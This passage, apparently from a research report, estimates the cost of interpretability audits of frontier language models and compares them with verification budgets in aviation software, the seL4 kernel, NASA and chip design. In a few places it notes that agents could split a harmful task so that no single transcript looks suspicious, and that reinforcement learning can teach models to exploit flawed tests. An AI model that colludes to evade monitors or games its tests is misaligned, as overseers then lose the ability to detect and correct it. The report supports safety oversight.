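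The most uncertain inputs for the full inventory are the number of versions and the size of the dictionaries, so the next table varies both. It pairs the smallest dictionaries with the 30-million-feature CLT and the two larger sizes with the 100-million-feature CLT. The estimate for 160 million features assumes that training tokens grow as n^0.65, the more favourable of the two rules discussed earlier.

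| SAE features per layer | One version | Ten versions, updating the tools | Ten versions, starting again each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | $8.9 million | $35 million | $89 million |
| 16 million | $38 million | $90 million | $380 million |
| 160 million | $390 million | $750 million | $3.9 billion |

The cost of auditing ranges from 1.7 to more than 700 times the cost of pretraining. Dictionary size affects it most, since going from the smallest dictionaries to the largest multiplies the cost of a single audit by more than 40. Auditing ten versions of a model costs two to four times as much as auditing one if the auditors can update their tools, and ten times as much if they can't.

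The saving from updating the SAEs is a guess, because McDougall and colleagues didn't report how much training they saved by reusing theirs. A tenth of the original training might be enough after light fine-tuning but far too little after months of reinforcement learning.

Developers could also give most versions a lighter check. Refitting the 20 probes, rerunning the agents and having specialists add 50 new labels per probe would cost about $16,000 per version. Investigators would then look closely only at the version due for release. They would lose some chances to catch a problem early, but if they later found something suspicious, they could check the saved versions to see when it first appeared.

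## Estimating the cost for models larger than today's

The largest known training runs used about 150 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. Nobody knows whether SAEs for a model trained at that scale would take a larger or smaller share of its pretraining compute. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it unclear whether the relative cost grows more slowly or faster than the models. The answer depends mainly on how many features a larger model needs.

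### How the share changes with size

Each layer of a standard dense transformer has about 12 × width² weights, with a third of them in the attention block and the rest in the MLP block. An SAE for that layer has 2 × n × width weights, where n is the number of features. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token for both, so SAEs on every layer take this share of pretraining compute:

share ≈ (2 × n × width × SAE tokens) / (12 × width² × training tokens)

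= (n / width) × (SAE tokens / training tokens) / 6

Depth doesn't affect the share, because each extra layer of the model needs one extra SAE. The share stays constant if dictionaries grow in proportion to width and SAE data grows in proportion to training data. If either grows more slowly, the share falls unless the other grows fast enough to compensate.

For DeepSeek-V3, with 16 million features per layer, n / width is 2,232. The SAEs train on one token for every 370 in pretraining, so the formula gives 2,232 / 370 / 6, or about 1, which agrees with the earlier figure of 102%.

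The agreement is partly luck. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, which happens to be almost the same number as 12 × width² × 61 layers. If a developer kept the width and depth but halved the active parameters, pretraining would cost half as much and the SAEs' share would double. Mixture-of-experts models could also be harder to audit because they store more parameters than they use per token. If the number of concepts a model learns depends on its total parameters, auditors would have to look for the concepts stored in all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, although DeepSeek paid to train only 37 billion per token.

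Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) cost more relative to SAEs as models get deeper, because each CLT feature writes to all later layers. With the same number of features per layer and the same tokens, a CLT costs (layers + 3) / 4 times as much as a set of SAEs. That is 16 times as much for DeepSeek-V3 and about 36 times as much for a model with 140 layers.

### Three scenarios for a model of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

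Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The developer scales up the design of DeepSeek-V3, increasing parameters and training tokens by about the same factor and keeping the same ratio of width to depth. The model then has a width of 16,384, 140 layers, 451 billion active parameters and 185 trillion training tokens. Pretraining costs about $500 million at $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the rate that Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies.

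- **Fixed dictionary:** The auditors use the same settings as for DeepSeek-V3. This makes sense if they only need fairly common concepts, and a larger model represents those in much the same way.
- **Dictionary growing with width:** The number of features per unit of width stays the same, and SAE data grows 12.5-fold, in step with training data.
- **Dictionary growing with concepts:** The model sees 12.5 times as many tokens, so it can learn concepts that are 12.5 times rarer. Templeton and colleagues found that the dictionary size needed to capture a concept grows in proportion to its rarity, so the auditors need 12.5 times as many features. They also need 12.5 times as much data to see each concept as often as before. Assuming that concepts grow with parameters gives almost the same result.

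The last column applies the same growth to the smaller CLT for DeepSeek-V3. That CLT has about 490,000 features per layer, trains on 16 billion tokens and takes 20% of pretraining compute. All figures assume ordinary code.

| Scenario | SAE features per layer | SAE tokens | SAEs compared with pretraining | SAE cost | CLT compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dictionary | 16 million | 40 billion | 3.5% | $18 million | 1.5% |
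| Growing with width | 37 million | 500 billion | 100% | $500 million | 44% |
| Growing with concepts | 200 million | 500 billion | 5.5 times | $2.8 billion | 2.4 times |

The assumption about training data matters as much as the one about dictionary size. If SAE tokens grew only as n^0.65, as in OpenAI's experiments, SAE training would take 14% of pretraining compute with a dictionary that grows with width, and 2.3 times pretraining compute with one that grows with concepts.

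If SAE tokens grow in proportion to features and developers keep scaling models as in this example, the share stays constant when the number of features per layer grows as the cube root of pretraining compute. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute then allows a little more than twice as many features per layer before the share rises. For the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model, that threshold is about 85 million features per layer.

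### Evidence on how fast dictionaries must grow

Assuming a fixed dictionary size seems too optimistic if auditors want to understand a larger model as well as a smaller one. Gao and colleagues found that, with 32 active features per token, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as the SAEs grew. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, notes that the number of features in superposition may grow with a model's capacity, which could explain this result.

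A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on three Qwen3 models. The SAE explained 79.6% of the variance in the model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 74.3% in the model with 8 billion. On a Llama model, quadrupling a dictionary of this size raised the explained variance by only 3.9 percentage points. If Qwen3 behaves similarly, the larger model might need about eight times as many features to reach 79.6%. Under the cube-root rule, it would get only a little more than twice as many, even if it had taken ten times as much compute to train.

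That calculation is rough and may overstate the cost. Both studies fixed the number of features active per token, but a larger model may use more concepts at once. If so, auditors could improve the reconstruction by letting more features be active, which adds little to the cost of training. Explaining the same share of variance also doesn't mean finding the same share of concepts.

The evidence on data favours the more expensive assumption. Koriagin and colleagues varied how many different activations they trained an SAE on while keeping the total amount of training the same. For dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 features, quality stopped improving at roughly 1,200 to 2,500 different activations per feature. At that rate, 16 million features would need 20 to 40 billion activations, which fits OpenAI's choice of 40 billion, and 200 million features would need up to 500 billion. In their experiments,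 replaying a smaller set of activations cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with little loss of quality, but it didn't reduce the compute for training.

Some layers also need larger dictionaries than others. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) compared 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all the layers of two Gemma 2 models. Adding features reduced error less in the middle and final layers than about five-sixths of the way through, where OpenAI measured its scaling law for GPT-4. An estimate based on OpenAI's layer could therefore be too low for the rest of the model. Halving the error takes about 46 times as many features if error falls as n^(−0.18), where n is the number of features, and about 1,000 times as many if it falls as n^(−0.1).

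Zaher and colleagues link these differences to the shape of the activations. In tests with artificial data, SAEs improved more slowly when the data had more dimensions and were left with a larger error when the data was more curved. The Gemma comparison is less controlled because the SAEs' training budgets varied with their size.

The cost could be even higher if the dictionary has to grow faster than the number of concepts. If SAEs waste features on curved concepts, as in an example Michaud and colleagues worked out, finding 12.5 times as many concepts would take 37 times as many features, and the SAEs would cost about 16 times as much as pretraining. Their experiments gave reasons to doubt that SAEs waste features this way in real models.

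Better methods could lower the cost. Ideal sparse kernels cut the SAE figures in the table to about a sixth, but they don't change how the cost grows. Splitting a dictionary into parts, as Switch SAEs do, could slow that growth if auditors added parts as the dictionary got larger. With 12 or 13 parts, the 200-million-feature dictionaries might take about 44% of pretraining compute instead of 550%. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) tries to reduce the overlap between the parts by activating several of them at once.

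Absorption is also worse in larger dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, found that it increased as dictionary size rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, though only slightly for a design called Matryoshka.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

These shares are relative to pretraining compute, but developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning than they used to. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the audit takes the same amount of compute, but its share of total training compute halves. The number of concepts may grow slowly during reinforcement learning, since a model can practise similar coding tasks millions of times.

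But the few concepts that reinforcement learning adds may be the ones auditors care about most, such as exploiting flawed tests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites research showing that SAEs trained on pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them. Auditors would therefore need to include transcripts from reinforcement learning in their SAE training data, and might have to update the SAEs several times as the model's training continues.

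### Transcripts a million tokens long

Investigations become more expensive when a model writes longer answers, but dictionary training doesn't. An agent working on a large program may read and write a million tokens before it does anything suspicious. The table applies the earlier prices for DeepSeek-V3 to longer transcripts, assuming the model could handle them. The reading cost is based on a person reading 250 words a minute at $100 an hour, with three words for every four tokens.

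| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at one layer | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Describing every activation at one layer with an NLA | $0.06 | $0.60 | $60 |
| A person reading the transcript | $5 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Attribution graph for one token, following 10,000 features | $1.20 | $12 | $1,200 |
| Attribution graph for one token, following every active feature | $28 | $2,800 | $28 million |

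The figure in the last row grows with the square of the number of tokens. The compute figures leave out the comparisons between tokens in the attention blocks, which would probably account for most of the compute at a million tokens.

Auditors can avoid most of this cost by using a probe to decide where to look. Suppose a probe flags 1,000 tokens in a million-token transcript. Tracing all 1,000 through the whole transcript costs $1.2 million, but tracing each through only the 10,000 tokens before it brings the total to $12,000. The shorter traces would leave out an instruction that the agent read half a million tokens earlier, so auditors would still have to search the older text by other means.

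Auditing is harder when many agents work together. If 1,000 agents each produce a million tokens, reading everything takes 50,000 hours and costs $5 million, about as much as pretraining DeepSeek-V3. The agents might also divide a harmful task so that no single transcript looks suspicious, and checking every pair of agents for this would take almost 500,000 comparisons. An attribution graph for one agent stops at the text of a message from another, so auditors have to trace the sender separately to find out why it wrote the message.

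### Unnamed concepts and AI investigators

More capable models may also use concepts that people have no words for, such as a useful pattern in proofs that no mathematician has noticed. This would raise both the number of labels and the cost of each one. If a specialist needs a day of experiments to understand a feature, instead of ten minutes to check its description, the cost rises from $17 to $800 per feature, or $800,000 for 1,000 features. But auditors don't always need a name for a feature. They can suppress an unnamed feature to see what it does, and use its direction as a probe if it turns out to matter.

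AI investigators could do much of this work. Replacing people would save little, because the $1.8 million of staff time in the circuit audit priced earlier is less than 0.4% of the cost of a $500 million model. The larger benefit would be that AI investigators could examine more. At $5 per million tokens, an agent could read the billion tokens from the 1,000 agents for $5,000 instead of $5 million. Auditing agents still miss many planted problems, so an agent that read everything could still overlook some. Developers might also spend the savings on more thorough audits, as researchers did when labels became cheaper.

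### Building the model to be interpretable

Developers could avoid paying to take a finished model apart by training one that is easier to understand from the start. In the best-known recent attempt, OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. Training starts with ordinary weights. After each step, the software sets all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

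The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance close to a target. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. Another circuit determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would weaken the average and make the model close too few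 brackets. Their test confirmed this, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Understanding each circuit took about one researcher-day, or $800 at $100 an hour. The resulting explanation covers a whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt. But the team studied only three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple.

But a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. A sparse model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 would cost $530 million to $5.3 billion to pretrain, and one as capable as the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would cost $50 billion to $500 billion. Even if the dictionary grows with the number of concepts, the SAEs cost only 5.5 times as much as pretraining. An ordinary model and its SAEs would then cost about 6.5 times as much as the ordinary model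 alone, so an interpretable model would have to cost less than that to save on training compute. A developer might still pay more for a fuller understanding than SAEs can give.

Much of the penalty comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Scattered zeros prevent a program from using the faster units efficiently. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think training methods and code could improve, but argue that even specially designed chips could not make these models as efficient as ordinary ones. They conclude that their method can't produce interpretable frontier models.

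No one has shown that the circuits stay readable in large models, either. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters as challenging, and DeepSeek-V3 uses about a thousand times as many for each token. There has been some progress in reducing the capability that models lose by being sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites work by Drori in which a model with a sparse core and an ordinary output layer loses less capability than a fully sparse one.

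OpenAI's researchers suggest more modest uses, such as building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and then looking for the same kinds of circuits in frontier models. With the extra compute that sparse models currently need, training one at GPT-3's level would take 10 to 100 times as much compute as pretraining DeepSeek-V3.

Alternatively, they could train a sparse model to match an existing model only on important tasks, such as those involving deception. If those tasks needed a thousandth of the original model's pretraining compute, the penalty would bring the total to 10–100% of pretraining compute. The researchers connect the two models with bridges, which translate activations from one to the other at every layer. In a small test, they changed the sparse model's record of the opening quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to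 write the other mark. Both models had only four layers, and a similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

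## What verification costs in safety-critical engineering

Engineers in some fields routinely spend more on checking a product than on designing it, so an audit that costs more than the training run may be less extravagant than it sounds. Verification, the work of showing that a product meets its written requirements, takes about half of project time in chip design and took 90% of the effort in one well-documented software project.

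### Aircraft software

Aircraft software must meet an international standard, DO-178C, which requires more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. The table combines the coverage rules, from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), with the number of lines of code a developer completes in a day, from Koopman's *Cost of highly safety critical software* (2018).

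| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How much of the code tests must cover | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition within every decision | 3–12 |
| B | Hazardous | Both outcomes of every decision | 8–20 |
| C | Major | Every statement | 15–40 |
| D | Minor | No set amount | 25–64 |
| E | None | Exempt from the standard | Not given |

Developers first write tests from the software's requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run, as *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Two tests can show the alarm both on and off. Level A requires a third, because testers must change the height alone and then the landing gear alone.

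A line of level A code takes five to eight times as long to develop as a line of level D code. If level D represents ordinary development, the extra assurance accounts for 81–88% of the cost at level A, nearly 70% at level B and about 40% at level C. These shares leave out the reviews and tests that level D already includes. But level A software may also be harder to write, which would make the shares too high.

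The daily figures come from a report on the website of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and apply to the previous version of the standard. The report labels them "industry experience", and its other cost models are less pessimistic. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a verification tool, estimates that a complex level A system costs more than $25 million, or about $100 a line, and takes five or more years. It gives the same range of 3 to 12 lines a day, so it probably isn't independent evidence.

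Measured against good consumer software instead of level D, level C can add more than 150% to the cost, according to *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020). The extra work would then make up more than 60% of the total cost.

Better methods can lower these costs. Airbus replaced many of its tests of small pieces of code with mathematical proofs, beginning with programs for the A380, A350 and A400M. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites industry surveys that suggest typical savings of 30–50%, but Airbus has published no figures of its own.

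### The seL4 kernel

The most detailed accounts of what a proof costs are about seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of the computer's hardware, so any bug in it can do almost unlimited damage. In the paper *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always follow a written specification.

The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one specifies what each operation does, the second specifies how, and the third is the C code. The team proved that the second never does anything the first doesn't allow, and then that the C code never does anything the second doesn't allow. A program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step of the proofs.

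Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort in person-years.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Building proof tools that other projects can reuse | 9 |
| Specifying seL4 and proving it correct | 11.5 |

Verification took 90% of the effort, or 84% excluding work on the reusable tools. The team expects that a similar kernel would now take 8 person-years, 6 of them (75%) for the proof.

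The original work on seL4 cost $362 per line of code, and the team estimates $127 per line for a repeat. They cite a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, calculates that this certification would cost about $8.7 million for the kernel, and says it would give less assurance than the proof.

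The comparison may understate the relative cost of proof, because the $1,000 figure is for software that goes through certification, while the seL4 figure covers only design, coding and proof.

While proving that the C code matched the more detailed specification, the researchers found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automated code analysis had caught only 16 of them.

Once the main proof existed, the team could prove further properties cheaply. Proving that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing data without authorization took 4.1 person-years, or $78 a line. They could do most of this work on the short abstract specification, and the earlier proofs established that the result also held for the C code.

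Changes to the kernel could require a lot of work on the proof, though. One change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

### NASA's independent checks

NASA pays a separate organisation to check its most critical software, in addition to each project's own checks. The programme, called independent verification and validation, dates from the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger accident. NASA requires the checkers to have their own budget, managers and technical judgement, and they choose which parts of the software to examine.

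NASA's programme for independently verifying and validating software cost $37.5 million in the 2013 fiscal year, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014). That was about 0.2% of NASA's budget of around $17 billion. The percentage is a poor measure of the cost of checking software, since most of NASA's budget pays for other things.

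The cost per project is more informative. In 2014, NASA selected 17 projects for independent checks but could afford only 13. It budgeted $25.5 million for the checks, or about $2 million for each project checked that year. The remaining third of the programme's money went to buildings and administration.

The benefit is much harder to measure. NASA's verification facility claimed that its work had reduced the risk of software rework by $1.6 billion in 2006. *Rocket science and big money*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that this was close to 10% of the agency's annual budget. If the programme cost about as much then as it did in 2013, the claim implies a return of more than $40 for every dollar spent.

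More careful estimates are lower. Conference slides by the company Dulos summarise a 2008 NASA study that found returns of 1.5 to 12. The study could not find a common method for calculating returns, and one method gave different answers for different projects.

### Chip design

Chip designers can't correct most errors after manufacture without making the chip again, so they test a simulated version thoroughly first. Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people working on chips. Siemens has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells verification software, but it has run the survey for many years and covers a large part of the industry.

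The share of labour seems to be higher. Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* found that projects had about one verification engineer for every design engineer, and that the designers spent 49% of their own time on verification. If the verification engineers did nothing else, verification took about 75% of all engineering time. In processor design, where five verification engineers per designer is not unusual, the same calculation gives 92%. Both results are rough because the survey counted engineers at each project's busiest point.

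An earlier edition of the survey also gave a different figure for project time. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that the figure had stayed at about 70% since 2008.

All this checking doesn't guarantee a working chip. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens does not attribute the fall to any single cause.

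### The audit budgets on the same scale

Verification doubles a project's cost if it makes up half of the total, and multiplies the cost by ten if it makes up 90%. The next table applies each field's ratio to the $5.3 million DeepSeek spent on pretraining and to a programme that spends $1 billion on development before any verification. It also includes the three audits of DeepSeek-V3 priced earlier.

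| Benchmark or audit | Share of total cost | Cost for DeepSeek-V3 | Cost for a $1 billion programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's independent checks | 0.2% | $12,000 | $2.2 million |
| Targeted audit | 11% | $640,000 | – |
| Circuit audit | 36% | $2.9 million | – |
| Aircraft software, level C compared with D | 38–40% | $3.2–3.6 million | $600–670 million |
| Chip design, by project time | 50% | $5.3 million | $1 billion |
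| Chip design, by engineers' time | 75% | $16 million | $2.9 billion |
| seL4, if repeated | 75% | $16 million | $3 billion |
| Aircraft software, level A compared with D | 81–88% | $23–39 million | $4.3–7.3 billion |
| Full inventory | 88% | $38 million | – |
| seL4, as carried out | 90% | $50 million | $9.3 billion |

By this measure, even the full inventory is no more expensive than checking flight-critical software. The circuit audit takes a slightly smaller share than the additional assurance for level C, and the targeted audit takes far less.

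Audits look relatively expensive in the table because DeepSeek's $5.3 million excludes salaries and earlier experiments, while the other fields' figures include nearly all of the engineers' work. If DeepSeek's research and development compute cost $25 million to $58 million, as estimated earlier, the full inventory would account for 39–60% of the total, about the same share as verification in chip design. But the aviation and chip design shares cover nearly all the checking of a product, while an interpretability audit would be added to ordinary safety testing.

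The last column has no entries for the audits because their costs don't grow in proportion to the cost of the model. Suppose half of the $1 billion pays for a training run as large as Grok 4's. In the earlier scenarios, the SAEs and the CLT for such a model cost between about $26 million and $4 billion, excluding labelling and salaries. The upper figure is four times what chip designers would spend on verification at half of project time, but slightly less than the amount the level A ratio gives.

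### What the same money buys

These ratios measure effort, and the same effort might provide much less assurance about a trained model. Aircraft engineers and the seL4 team could check their systems against written requirements, but nobody has a comparable specification for a chatbot.

Writing a specification is hard even for simple software. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) uses the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. A function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy a specification that only required the output to be in ascending order and as long as the input. If the specification also required every number in the output to come from the input, the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A specification that forbids a model from misleading its users would have to define much vaguer terms.

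Code coverage isn't a useful measure of testing for trained models either. A single prompt runs nearly every line of the software that operates DeepSeek-V3, so testers could reach full statement coverage almost immediately and learn nothing about the model. Its behaviour depends on 671 billion weights, and the software performs the same few kinds of multiplication whatever their values. The closest equivalent would be testing every feature, but auditors don't have a complete list of features.

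The seL4 team could also change the kernel to make it easier to verify. They ruled out some features of the C language, limited when the hardware could interrupt the kernel, and, to prove confidentiality, replaced the part that decides which program runs next. A developer can't easily redesign one part of a trained model, and training a model to have simple circuits from the start currently takes far more compute.

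Size is another difficulty. *Benchmarking Crimes* cites research showing that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, so doubling the specification makes the proof about four times as long. Engineers can reduce the work by splitting a system into independent parts. Ideally, splitting it into ten equal parts cuts the work to a tenth. Splitting would probably have helped little with seL4, where almost everything depends on everything else, and the overlapping features in a language model may be even harder to separate.

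The seL4 proof rules out whole classes of faults, such as crashes and data written to the wrong place in memory, as long as the compiler, the hardware and a few other components work correctly. A clean audit of a model only makes it less likely that the model has certain problems, and nobody knows by how much.

But engineers also rely on checks that prove less than they seem to. Klein and colleagues describe a program that divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Two tests, one with 4 and 2 and the other with 8 and 16, run every line and try both outcomes of its only decision. The program still fails on 0 and −1, because it tries to divide by zero. The seL4 proof doesn't show that the kernel is secure for every purpose, either. Auditing a model therefore differs from verifying other systems partly in degree, although the engineers of those systems usually know what they have left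 unchecked.

### The case for paying anyway

DO-178C sets no requirements for software whose failure would not affect safety. Software that could cause a crash costs several times as much per line as software whose failure would have minor effects, and aircraft makers accept this expense. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that following the earlier version of the standard is generally expensive, but credits its rules with helping to produce systems with "excellent operational histories". If a frontier model could cause harm on the scale of an air disaster or worse, a cost several times that of training would not by itself make an audit unreasonable.

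This is a good argument against rejecting audits on price alone, but it doesn't show that they are worth the money. Decades of safe flights support aviation's methods, and interpretability audits have no such record. A developer might make a model safer by spending the same amount on behavioural tests, or on ordinary software that limits what the model can do. Engineers could at least check that software against a specification, using methods they already trust.

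The costs are also easier to bear in the other fields. Engineers try to keep the most critical code small, and the seL4 team had only 8,700 lines of code to prove correct. They can also spread the cost over a product's long life. Level A certification can take five years or more, and a language model would probably be obsolete by then.

NASA's four unfunded projects show that even organisations that accept the need for independent checks don't always pay for all of them. AI developers' recent commitments also look small compared with the engineering ratios. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion in its partnership with Accenture over five years, an average of $200 million a year. That is about 1% of its spending on compute and infrastructure in 2026, if spending in the second half of the year matches the first.
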